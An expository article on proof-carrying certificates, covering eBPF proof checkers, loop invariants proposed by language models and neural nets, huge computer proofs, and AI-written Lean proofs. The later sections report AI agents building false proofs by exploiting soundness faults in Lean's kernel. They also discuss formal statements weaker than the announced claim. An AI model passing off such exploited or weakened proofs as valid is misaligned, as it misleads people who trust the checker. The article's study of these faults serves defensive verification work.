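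Developers can add algebraic rules without changing the checker's code. The rules are stored in a table, and each needs only its own short proof. Cai and colleagues added 13 rules, with a median of 35 lines of Lean per rule. Connecting the C code to the Lean checker took 52,398 lines of proof for correctness and 12,863 for the limits on time and memory. The team used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to develop the proofs and much of the code, and Lean checked every proof.

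Keel's trusted computing base still includes:

- the eBPF verifier, which constructs the condition
- the formal definitions of fixed-width arithmetic, the C subset and the kernel functions that Keel calls
- a 268-line program that prints the verified code as ordinary C
- the C compiler

If the verifier constructs the wrong condition, Keel can accept a valid proof that doesn't show the program is safe. Keel also doesn't catch programs that the verifier wrongly accepts without requiring a proof.

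Cai and colleagues compared Keel with BCF's checker on BCF's own test data. With either checker, the kernel loaded the same 1,226 of the 1,588 program files. They also tested 1,891 certificates outside the kernel. Both checkers accepted the same 1,522, and Keel accepted 16 other valid ones that BCF's checker rejected because it couldn't evaluate some of their operations. Finally, they ran Keel on 64 million randomly altered certificates, and it never crashed, hung or leaked memory.

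Keel also checks certificates 1.3 times as fast in total as BCF's checker inside the kernel, though it uses slightly more memory. About 98.6% of certificates take 12 to 13 microseconds to check with either program. For the rest, which are larger, the median is 55 microseconds with Keel and 110 with BCF's checker. Keel stores each expression only once, so it can test whether two expressions are equal by comparing two integers.

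### Larger analyses, safe languages or certificates

Linux developers could instead improve the verifier's analysis. If it tracked relations between registers, such as "start plus length equals 800", it would accept the stack-trace program without a certificate, and users wouldn't need a solver or a new compiler. Prevail, a verifier that runs outside the kernel, tracks such relations. Cai and colleagues object that doing so in the kernel would add too much code and slow verification. Sun argues that any addition to the verifier's state affects how it handles every instruction, while proof rules are independent of one another. This independence makes a proof checker easier to maintain, but the 13 bugs show that individual rules can still be wrong.

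The more varied the rejected programs are, the more the analysis would have to grow. In reply to Sun's proposal, Starovoitov (2025) said that many of the failures he had looked at were similar, and asked which gaps there were besides the three in Sun's research paper. If a few patterns cause most of the rejections, adding support for them to the verifier may take less work than maintaining a proof checker. Sun answered with cases that he considers hard to fix with small changes. In one, the program checks that a copy of a number is at most 499, then uses the original as a position in a 501-byte record. The verifier doesn't apply the limit to the original, so it calculates that the position could be as high as 511.

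Writing kernel extensions in a safe language would avoid much of this analysis. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that the verifier has become a liability, partly because programs can call a growing number of unsafe kernel functions that bypass its guarantees. BCF's certificates don't solve this problem, since they prove only the conditions that the verifier generates. With the framework *Rex*, developers write extensions in the safe part of Rust, and a small runtime handles errors, stack overflow and programs that don't stop. Developers no longer have to satisfy a separate verifier, but the kernel has to trust the Rust compiler and the runtime. It also needs a way to check that the code came from that compiler, such as a signature.

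BCF keeps the verifier in the trusted computing base and adds a proof checker alongside it. Certificates could shrink that base only if they replaced most of the verifier's analysis. Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021) proposed a proof-carrying design in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers*. Cai and colleagues say that ExoBPF, an earlier project of this kind, ended after its proofs turned out to be very large.

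Types could keep the certificates smaller. *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza and Zavalia, 2025) describes a tool that infers detailed types outside the kernel, so only a type checker has to run in the trusted environment. The tool outperformed Prevail on most of the paper's industrial benchmarks.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes certificates that work like stack maps but can include arithmetic. For a loop that reads a packet, the certificate might relate the loop counter and the current address to the end of the packet. The kernel would check that this relation is a loop invariant and that it makes every read safe. Fink's group has a prototype for a subset of eBPF, and its early results suggest that certificates help most with large programs, where the current verifier explores many paths. The producer and the kernel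 would also have to share a safety policy covering every kernel function a program may call, and someone would have to update it as Linux changes.

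## Invariants proposed by untrusted learners

Fink's proposed certificates need an invariant for every loop. As in proof-carrying code, the user doesn't have to trust the source of an invariant, so a producer can get suggestions from simple heuristics, neural networks or language models.

Take a loop that starts with x = y = 0 and adds 1 to x and 2 to y as long as x < n, where n is a whole number and n ≥ 0. The claim is that y = 2n when the loop ends. An invariant that proves this has to meet three conditions:

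- It holds when the program first reaches the loop.
- If it holds and x < n, it still holds after one more pass.
- If it holds and x ≥ n, then y = 2n.

| Candidate | Holds at the start | Preserved by each pass | Implies the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2n | no | no | yes |
| y ≤ 2n | yes | no | no |
| y = 2x | yes | yes | no |
| y = 2x and x ≤ n | yes | yes | yes |

The candidate y ≤ 2n is true of every state the loop reaches, but it isn't inductive. With n = 3, it allows the unreachable state x = 0, y = 6, and the next pass from there makes y equal to 8.

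The candidate y = 2x does rule it out, and each pass preserves the equation because 2x + 2 = 2(x + 1). But the equation alone would allow the loop to end with x = 4 and y = 8 when n is 3. Adding x ≤ n prevents this. A pass happens only when x < n, so x + 1 is still at most n. At the end, x is both at least n and at most n, so x = n and y = 2n.

None of the three conditions contains a loop, so an SMT solver can test each one as an ordinary formula. Here the formulas are linear, and algorithms exist to decide every linear formula over the whole numbers. If a program multiplies variables together, no algorithm can decide all the formulas that may arise.

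### Learning from counterexamples

When a candidate fails, the solver can return a counterexample, which helps the learner improve its next guess. Houdini, which Cormac Flanagan and Rustan Leino introduced in 2001, starts with a long list of conditions and deletes those that counterexamples refute. Suppose the list for the loop above is x = 0, y ≤ 10, y ≤ 2n, x ≤ n and y = 2x. All five hold at the start. The first pass changes x to 1, so Houdini deletes x = 0. A pass from x = 5, y = 10 breaks y ≤ 10, so Houdini deletes that too.

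Houdini keeps the other three conditions. The condition y ≤ 2n isn't inductive by itself, but y = 2x and x < n together imply that 2x + 2 ≤ 2n, so each pass preserves it. Houdini always finishes, because every round deletes at least one condition. But it can't add new ones, so if y = 2x were missing from the list, Houdini would also delete y ≤ 2n and keep only x ≤ n, which doesn't prove the claim.

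In ICE learning, which Pranav Garg, Christof Löding, P. Madhusudan and Daniel Neider introduced in 2014, the learner can form new candidates. Each failed check gives it one of three kinds of example:

- A positive example is a state that the invariant must include, such as a starting state.
- A negative example is a state that the invariant must exclude, because the loop would end there with the wrong result.
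- An implication is a pair of states, the second of which follows from the first in one pass. If the invariant includes the first, it must include the second.

With states written as (x, y, n), learning might go like this:

| Candidate | Counterexample | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| y = 2n | (0, 0, 3) | positive |
| y ≤ 2n | (0, 6, 3) → (1, 8, 3) | implication |
| y = 2x | (4, 8, 3) | negative |
| y = 2x and x ≤ n | none | |

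Implications are needed because the second counterexample doesn't show how to repair the candidate. The learner could add (1, 8, 3) or remove (0, 6, 3). The right choice depends on whether the program can reach (0, 6, 3), which is the sort of question the invariant is supposed to settle. If the learner were wrongly required to include (1, 8, 3), no valid invariant would be left, because two more passes from that state end the loop with y = 12 instead of 6.

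ICE doesn't depend on a particular learning method, and Garg and others later combined it with decision trees. The search may never end, since there are infinitely many candidates. If it ends, the proof depends only on the three checks of the final candidate.

### Language models that propose invariants

In 2023 Kexin Pei and colleagues tested how well language models predict invariants by comparing the models' answers with those of Daikon, a tool that runs a program and reports conditions that held each time. In *InvBench*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) object that this method would mark a > 0 as wrong if Daikon had reported a ≥ 1, although the two are equivalent for whole numbers. Daikon's answers may also be false for runs it hasn't observed.

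Other early experiments did use a verifier. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025) describes one in which models often needed many attempts to produce a correct invariant, so the verifier had to run many times. The experimenters therefore trained a program to rank the suggestions.

Wei and colleagues measured whether a model's suggestion saves time for UAutomizer, a leading conventional verifier that finds invariants without language models. They used 226 C programs from SV-COMP, an annual software verification competition. The model proposes one condition at one point in the program, and UAutomizer then works on two questions in parallel:

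- Does the condition always hold at that point?
- Does the program meet its goal if the condition holds there?

If the suggested condition holds, and the program meets its goal assuming that condition, then the program meets its goal. If the program can fail even under that assumption, then it fails, even if the suggestion was wrong, because assuming the condition only removes possible runs.

A correct invariant can still be useless for a proof. In one example, the goal is to show that x is never 145. The condition x > 0 is true but doesn't help, while "x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7" is enough, because 145 leaves a remainder of 5.

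Half of the 226 problems were easy, meaning UAutomizer solved them within 30 seconds. OpenAI's o3 did best on these, with correct invariants for 39.8% and a speedup for 28.3%. The hard half took UAutomizer between 30 and 600 seconds, and no model sped up more than one of those 113 problems. The invariants from o3 were correct for 29.2% of the hard problems but never saved time.

Developers had by then built several verifiers around language models. Loopy filters a model's suggestions with Houdini's method, LaM4Inv takes them apart and reassembles the pieces that pass a check, and Lemur backtracks when a suggestion fails. Wei and colleagues compared each tool with UAutomizer on the problems its own developers had chosen, with a limit of ten minutes:

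| Tool | Problems | Solved by the tool | Solved by UAutomizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaM4Inv | 316 | 299 | 299 |
| Loopy | 469 | 403 | 413 |
| Lemur | 47 | 19 | 0 |

UAutomizer needed only 10 seconds per problem to solve 299 problems in the first set, while LaM4Inv solved 144 within that limit. UAutomizer scored zero on Lemur's set because the problems were chosen from those it can't solve in ten minutes. But Lemur also solved 12 of 50 randomly chosen problems that UAutomizer had failed to solve, so its advantage doesn't come only from the choice of problems.

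In 2026 the same group expanded the study to 866 problems and newer models, and named its method Quokka. With a limit of 60 seconds, including the model's time, Quokka with GPT-5.2 solved 21 problems that UAutomizer didn't solve alone. Taking the best of eight suggestions raised this to 25. Lemur and another elaborate tool, Clause2Inv, each gained only 13 with the same model.

With a limit of 500 seconds, Quokka's gain fell to 1 problem, or to 3 with eight suggestions. Wei and colleagues conclude that models struggle with the hardest problems. However, they had selected problems that UAutomizer can solve within its time budget, so the models could add few. On Lemur's 47 problems, Quokka with GPT-5.2 solved 24 within 250 seconds.

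Most of Quokka's failures were timeouts. Wei and colleagues examined 50 of them by hand and found only 7 incorrect invariants. In 19 cases the model had repeated the goal, which left UAutomizer with the original problem, and in 4 more it had nearly repeated it. Another 9 invariants were true but trivial, 5 were strong but too hard to use in time, and in the last 6 cases the goal itself was false.

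### Training on a verifier's invariants

A conventional verifier can supply many correct invariants for training, but they aren't always good examples. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (Pinto, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that starts with x = 0 and y = 100, then adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y until y ≤ 0. The goal is to show that x > y at the end. UAutomizer proves this with an invariant that lists 21 cases, such as "x ≥ 45 and y ≥ 21".

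The equation 5x + 3y = 300 also works as an invariant. It holds at the start, and each pass adds 15 to the left side and subtracts 15 from it. When y is 0 or less, 5x is at least 300, so x is at least 60 and therefore greater than y.

Pinto and colleagues had a language model rewrite UAutomizer's invariants in simpler forms like this. They kept only the rewrites that UAutomizer confirmed, and trained small models on them. When they trained on the raw invariants instead, the share of well-formed answers from Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, fell from 99.2% to 81.3%. These are some of their results on 123 problems that take UAutomizer at least 15 seconds:

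| Source of invariants | Correct | Saved time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer alone | | | 193 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.4% | 37.1% | 163 s |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8% | 11.1% | 186 s |
| Qwen3-4B trained on the rewrites | 44.4% | 24.7% | 166 s |

About half of GPT-5.2's correct invariants saved no time. On its own, UAutomizer timed out on 20 of the problems, and with GPT-5.2's invariants it solved only two or three of those in each run.

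The average times assume that UAutomizer also works on the original problem and that the user takes whichever answer comes first, so a bad suggestion can't raise the average above 193 seconds. The method shortens the wait but may not reduce total computation, because it runs three verification tasks at once instead of one.

### Ranking functions for termination

The invariants above show that a loop never ends with the wrong result, but the loop might still run forever. A ranking function rules this out by assigning a number to every state. The number must never be negative while the loop runs, and each pass must lower it by at least 1. For the first loop, n − x works, so the loop makes at most n passes. The minimum decrease is necessary because the sequence 1, ½, ¼, ... decreases forever without becoming negative.

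A ranking function sometimes needs an invariant. If each pass added an integer d to x instead of adding 1, n − x would decrease only if d were positive, so the certificate would have to include the invariant d ≥ 1 and a proof that each pass preserves it.

The claim that a program runs forever needs a different certificate, such as a run that returns exactly to an earlier state. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tests whether language models can tell which programs terminate. When a model predicts that a program doesn't terminate, the prompt requires a witness in SV-COMP's format, and UAutomizer can check whether the witness describes a possible run.

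### Neural networks as certificates

Every deterministic loop that stops has a ranking function, the number of passes left, but that function may have no convenient formula. Giacobbe's neural certificates can represent such functions, and the networks learn from simulated runs, so nobody has to supply correct examples.

Suppose training on the first loop produces a network that computes max(0, 0.9(n − x) − 2), and the checker requires a decrease of at least 0.5 per pass. When x is 10 below n, the value is 7, and the next pass lowers it to 6.1. But when x is 2 below n, the value is 0 before and after the pass. If the training runs contained few states near the end of the loop, training could easily miss this failure. The checker returns this state as a counterexample, and further training might produce max(0, 0.9(n − x)), which decreases by 0.9 on every pass.

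This check is simple because the network has only one max operation. In general, the solver has to consider two cases for each max, depending on which argument is larger. It has to do this twice, because it compares the network's output before and after a pass, so 30 max operations give up to 2⁶⁰ combinations. Solvers can usually exclude many of them together, but in the worst case the problem is as hard as SAT. A larger network may fit the simulated runs better, but it also makes the check harder.

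Giacobbe also applies neural certificates to control and to probabilistic systems. In control, the network can assign each state a number so that every starting state has a negative number, every unsafe state has a positive one, and no step takes the number from negative to zero or above. The condition that the number is negative is then an inductive invariant that excludes the unsafe states.

In a probabilistic system, the ranking number only has to fall on average. For example, if x falls by 1 with probability 2/3 and rises by 1 with probability 1/3, it falls by an average of 1/3 per step. Starting from 30, it takes 90 steps on average to reach 0, but no fixed number of steps guarantees that a run will get there.

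### Whether checking is easier than learning

Barrett and colleagues call this general approach certifiable machine learning and subtitle their article "Learn but verify". Giacobbe assumes that checking a certificate is "much simpler than finding one".

The theory supports him for programs with linear arithmetic. A solver can decide the three conditions for any linear candidate, while no algorithm can find an invariant for every such program. Quokka's results look less favourable. GPT-5.2 took about 1.1 seconds to propose an invariant, but UAutomizer often ran out of time trying to confirm or use it. In one program, the variables c and y both start at 0 and go up by 1 on every pass through the loop. A model proposed c = y, which is plainly true, but UAutomizer couldn't confirm it within the time limit.

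The 1.1 seconds don't include training the model, though, and UAutomizer had a harder task than checking the three conditions. It had to decide whether c = y holds in every run of a program that also adds up fifth powers. Checking a single pass only requires knowing that c = y implies c + 1 = y + 1. UAutomizer could also accept y ≤ 2n as correct for the first loop, even though it isn't inductive, but it would have to find something like y = 2x on its own.

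The amount of work needed to check a result therefore depends on how much information the producer supplies. For example, to confirm that one list is a sorted version of another, a checker must check that both contain the same items, which can take about as much work as sorting them. If the sorting program also records each item's original position, the checker can do this in time proportional to the length of the list.

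A producer of invariants can supply all the conditions needed for an inductive proof, along with the solver's proof that no counterexample exists, as in the eBPF certificates. However, UAutomizer was still part of the trusted computing base in the experiments by Wei, Pinto and their colleagues.

The refutation for a neural certificate may have to cover a huge number of cases, so it could also be slow to check. A short formula is usually a better certificate if the producer can find one. In Pinto and colleagues' example, replacing 21 cases with the formula 5x + 3y = 300 made verification twice as fast.

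## Very large and AI-written mathematical proofs

Some theorems have no known proof that a person could read in full. The first famous example was the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with more than a thousand hours of computer time. By this theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours.

The argument supposes that some maps need a fifth colour and considers one with as few regions as possible. No region of this map can have only three neighbours. If a region did, one could merge it into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, and restore the region in a colour its neighbours don't use. Mathematicians call a pattern reducible if it can't occur in a smallest counterexample.

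Euler's formula implies that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. The four colour theorem would therefore follow if all such regions were reducible. Alfred Kempe published a proof along these lines in 1879, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five neighbours.

Appel and Haken replaced that case with nearly 2,000 larger patterns. They argued largely by hand that a smallest counterexample must contain at least one of them, and used a computer to show that all of them are reducible. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas needed only 633 patterns, but readers still had to trust their programs.

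In 2005, Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four-color theorem in Rocq, using the 633 patterns. He wrote a program in Rocq's own language that tests whether a pattern is reducible, and proved that the program is correct whenever it returns "yes". Rocq's proof kernel then ran the program on every pattern. This technique, known as reflection, avoids writing out each step of a long calculation as a logical inference. Readers no longer have to trust the program that tests the patterns. But the kernel needs a fast way to run programs, and a bug there could let a false theorem pass.

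The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid stacking grocers use for oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof with about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned it to twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain of the proof but couldn't certify all the calculations. The journal published it in 2005.

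Hales had by then started the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof, which his team completed in 2014. Most of the proof is in the proof assistant HOL Light. For the thousands of linear programs, an ordinary solver found the multipliers and HOL Light checked them. Proving about a thousand nonlinear inequalities took some 5,000 hours of processor time. The team used Isabelle, another proof assistant, to list the possible arrangements of neighbouring balls, then restated the result by hand as an assumption in HOL Light. The trusted computing base therefore includes both proof assistants and that short translation.

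### Proofs of 200 terabytes and two petabytes

SAT solvers have produced even larger proofs, for problems that are easy to state. One such problem is to colour the whole numbers from 1 to n so that no colour contains two numbers and their sum. The two numbers may be the same. With two colours, this is possible for n = 4, with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue, but not for n = 5. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4. Then 3 and 5 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 4 = 5. But 2 + 3 = 5, so blue contains two numbers and their sum.

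Marijn Heule showed in 2017 that with five colours the limit is 160, a value known as Schur number five. A valid colouring of the numbers up to 160 proves that the limit is at least 160, and a computer can check it instantly. Showing that no colouring reaches 161 required a proof of about two petabytes.

The formula for 161 needs only 805 variables, one for each combination of a number and a colour. Some clauses require every number to have a colour. The rest require, for each colour and each sum a + b = c, that a, b and c don't all have that colour.

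A year earlier, Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek had solved a similar problem with two colours, in which no Pythagorean triple (numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where a² + b² = c²) may be all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Each number has a variable that is true if the number is red. For each triple, the clause "a or b or c" rules out three blue numbers, and "not a or not b or not c" rules out three red ones.

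The formula was too hard for a single run of a solver, so they split it into about a million cases. For instance, the values of two variables x and y give these three cases:

- x is true
- x is false and y is true
- x is false and y is false

A program that looked ahead at the effects of each choice decided which variables to split on. Ordinary solvers then refuted the cases in parallel, which took about two days on 800 processor cores. The full certificate was about 200 terabytes and contained a DRAT proof for each case and another proof that the cases covered every possible assignment. Heule and colleagues stored a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, from which others could regenerate the full certificate.

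For Schur number five, Heule split the problem into more than ten million cases and checked the proof with a formally verified checker. A SAT proof covers only the formula, so the program that generates the formula can still be wrong. Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later ruled out this kind of error for the Pythagorean triples problem by proving in Rocq that the formula matches the mathematical statement.

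### Whether a proof has to be readable

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. He argued that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check every step. Nobody had done this for Appel and Haken's calculations. People accepted the theorem because they considered the computer reliable, much as they would accept an experimental result.

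Tymoczko illustrated the point with Simon, an imaginary Martian who is a brilliant mathematician. At first Simon gives proofs that others can follow. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and his admirers accept them because "Simon says".

Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how people find out that they have one, but isn't part of what makes it a proof. On this view, a computer is just a better means of surveying. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on experience to decide whether to trust a long calculation. Kempe's proof supports both replies, because it was short enough to survey and readers still missed the mistake for eleven years.

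Certificates also weaken the comparison with Simon. Appel and Haken's readers had to trust the programs that produced the result, while Gonthier's readers need to trust only a checker that people also use for thousands of other proofs. Tymoczko is right that the evidence is partly empirical, because running a checker is a physical process that can go wrong, but anyone can repeat the check on a different computer, ideally with a different program.

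### Stored proofs and protected theorems

A proof assistant's design affects how easily a second program can repeat its check. In the late 1960s, Nicolaas de Bruijn designed Automath, a system that wrote every proof out in full so that a simple, separate program could check it. Lean and Rocq follow this approach by expanding users' short commands into complete proof terms, similar to the LF terms in proof-carrying code. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that users can extract these terms and verify them without trusting the rest of Lean.

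Robin Milner's LCF, from the 1970s, can check proofs without storing them. It has a data type called "theorem", and only the functions in its kernel can create values of that type. One function takes the theorems "A" and "A implies B" and returns the theorem "B". If the first theorem is "C" instead, the function reports an error. No function turns an arbitrary formula into a theorem, so even a badly written proof-search program can produce only theorems that follow from the rules. Isabelle and HOL Light use this design.

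An LCF-style system saves memory because it can discard each step after performing it. Its kernel can also be tiny, and HOL Light's has about 400 lines. However, a user who wants to check the proof independently has nothing to check unless the system recorded the steps. The producer's code also runs in the same process as the kernel, so the user has to trust the programming language to prevent that code from creating a "theorem" without going through the kernel.

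### Proofs written by AI

Flyspeck took more than ten years, but AI models have since made formal proofs much less work to write. In *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, Stérin (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on an existing Rocq proof about the longest time that a very simple computer with four internal states can run before it halts. With no human input beyond the prompt, the model proved 258 of the 260 lemmas, and 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. Part of this result may reflect memory if the model had seen the originals in training.

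AI companies now publish new theorems with formal proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on ten long-standing problems. The results come with Lean formalizations, and OpenAI claims to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but it didn't reveal how many other problems it had tried without success (Willison, 2026). A formal proof doesn't show that the ideas are new. According to experts interviewed by Scientific American, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

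OpenAI's release in October 2026 was much larger, with 722 manuscripts by one press count, but only 290 results had Lean code. For the rest, readers have to judge the written argument. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad mathematicians used to reveal themselves by writing badly and emphasizing the wrong things. AI models' arguments, however, look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

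People and checkers can also divide the work. Anthropic describes a result on the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude found the result after being asked to resolve the Riemann Hypothesis. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the argument and how it related to earlier work, while Claude and a third employee wrote a Lean proof that passed comparator.

Alpöge published his claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, without a readable version. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* traces the argument to Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He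 admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

This is close to the situation Tymoczko imagined, except that nobody has to take Claude's word for the result. But a certificate doesn't give people the understanding they also want from a proof. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician James Maynard calls it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and notes that no human fully understands it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era".

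### Theorems that differ from the claim

A small change in a formal statement can make a famous problem trivial. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, p and q. If the formal version requires only p or q to be prime, the proof takes one line, because p can always be 2.

Other slips come from the conventions of the proof assistant. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and the condition n − 5 ≥ 0 is true for every n, even if it was meant to exclude numbers below 5. Dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions don't make the logic inconsistent, but they can change what a familiar formula means.

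Such mistakes have been common even in benchmarks that people wrote to test AI. In 2025 Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh reviewed miniF2F, a widely used collection of 488 competition problems, and found that the formal and informal statements did not match for more than half of them. A model can then fail on a problem because the formal version is false, or get credit for proving an easier one.

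A formal statement is safest when other people wrote it before the proof existed and have used it for other purposes. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work behind Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. The project also used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. If the definitions had been badly wrong, proofs of known theorems like this one would probably have failed.

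Writing such definitions also takes care. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must return something for every input. Mathlib therefore assigns a value there, and the formal hypothesis excludes that point so that the choice can't affect it.

Sometimes the formal theorem is reasonable but weaker than the announced result. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the released Lean proof establishes only "weak existence". Roughly, this means that a sequence of approximations has a limit, but not that the limit has the required properties. The official problem description excludes such a proof unless other arguments establish those properties. If the critic is right, the error is in the press release,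 and even a perfect proof checker would have accepted the proof.

### Faults in Lean's proof kernel

AI models have also become good at finding faults in proof checkers. The two faults from July 2026 described at the start were followed by several more. These are the main ones that could lead Lean's kernel to accept a false theorem:

| Fixed | Kind of fault | What other checks caught |
|---|---|---|
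| 22 July | Missing check for undefined variables in one kind of definition | Comparator was not affected |
| 28 July | Missing type check in some data-type definitions | The current version of nanoda rejected the false proof, but comparator didn't |
| 10 August | Failure to recognize that some types could be propositions | Comparator was affected unless users added a checker such as nanoda |
| 21 August | Answers about whether two expressions are equal depended on earlier questions | Nanoda rejected both known false proofs |
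| 21 August | Wrong answer about whether a malformed expression is a proposition | Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 21 August | Memory corruption after a counter overflowed | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were not affected |

The second fault made the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture possible. The developers' account, quoted by skybrian, says Kumar's original file also passed a week-old copy of nanoda. That copy still had the nanoda bug mentioned at the start, which its developer had fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Users who rely on a second checker therefore need the latest version of both checkers.

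Another independent checker, lean4lean, shared Lean's fault because its code for data types is a port of the official kernel's.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the third fault among a dozen changes to the kernel, some of which only add protection. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the last three faults, which he found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) explains that the equality test sometimes returns "no" for equal expressions. This is normally safe because it can only make the kernel reject a valid proof. But the kernel also combined earlier "yes" results, which could change the result of a later test. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two false proofs.

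The malformed-expression fault is more worrying for anyone who relies on a second checker, because nanoda accepted the same false proof without anyone having to combine two bugs. The developers believe lean4lean does not have this fault. So each of these independent checkers accepted one of the false proofs, but a user who ran current versions of both would have caught them.

According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the last three faults occur only with deliberately constructed input. They therefore don't cast doubt on ordinary proofs, but they matter when a proof comes from an untrusted producer. The same release fixes the text-cutting bug outside the kernel, which Trail of Bits found while testing GPT-5.6 for code review.

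Lean's developers also found that old versions of GMP, a library the kernel uses for large whole numbers, could produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean now requires a newer version. It also rejects numbers larger than 128 megabytes, unless the user raises the limit, so that a short proof can't make the kernel use unlimited time and memory on arithmetic.

Other proof assistants have had similar problems. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote that people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, acknowledges that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs.

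### Comparator and the Lean Kernel Arena

Comparator deals with a different danger. Lean source files can contain code that runs while Lean compiles them, and this code can even change the meaning of the lines that follow. A dishonest file could therefore display one theorem and prove another. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) describes how comparator avoids this:

1. The user writes a trusted file that contains the intended statement.
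2. Comparator compiles the producer's files in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can do.
3. It exports the resulting definitions and proof as plain data.
4. It compares the exported statement with the trusted one and has the kernel check the proof.

The compiled version of the producer's code never leaves the sandbox. Comparator can't detect a mistake in the trusted statement. Users can run other checkers on the exported data to guard against faults in the kernel.

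The Lean Kernel Arena compares such checkers on the same tests. In late November 2026 it listed more than a dozen, including versions in Rust, Lean and x86-64 assembly. Nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the tests and accepted 148 of the 150 valid ones.

AI agents can now write checkers too, which makes it easier to add more. One agent wrote a Lean kernel in Vow, a new programming language. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* includes a description of this kernel as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", yet the kernel accepted two of the 97 invalid proofs and declined to judge another 11. Having many checkers is therefore less useful than it seems unless each one is reliable and they make different mistakes.

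An independent checker is also hard to write without a complete description of what it should accept. Thomas, who co-wrote the comparator article, complains that Lean's logic is still partly defined by "whatever the kernel accepts". Someone who settles unclear points by reading the official code may copy its mistakes.

### Smaller and proved kernels

Paulson asks in the title of his post why Lean's kernel does so much. In Isabelle, a program outside the kernel builds each new data type from simpler parts and proves its basic properties with the kernel's rules. A bug in that program can make a definition fail, but it can't create a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles data types itself, and the Collatz fault was in that code.

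A smaller kernel usually needs longer proofs, because it can take fewer steps at once. Moving data types out of Lean's kernel would also mean rebuilding a large part of the system. Joachim Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models is a compromise similar to translation validation. It translates data-type definitions into simpler ones and has the results checked, while mathematicians use Lean as before. It catches both false proofs that exploited the equality test.

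Developers can also prove a checker correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche and con-ron, the two proved checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof, also address possible flaws in Lean's logic, which another unproved checker would reproduce. Kumar's company uses Candle, a verified checker he helped write, and published the false Collatz disproof partly to promote Candle.

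By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so a soundness proof has to assume something further. The proofs for con-leche and con-ron assume that set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt. Both checkers also reject or decline some valid proofs. In the arena, each accepted 144 of the 150.

Con-leche is written in Lean, so a fault in Lean's runtime, such as the counter overflow, might still affect it. A user can reduce this risk by also running con-ron or nanoda, which are written in Rust. A second implementation can reveal faults in the underlying software, and a soundness proof complements it by covering logical errors that several checkers might share.

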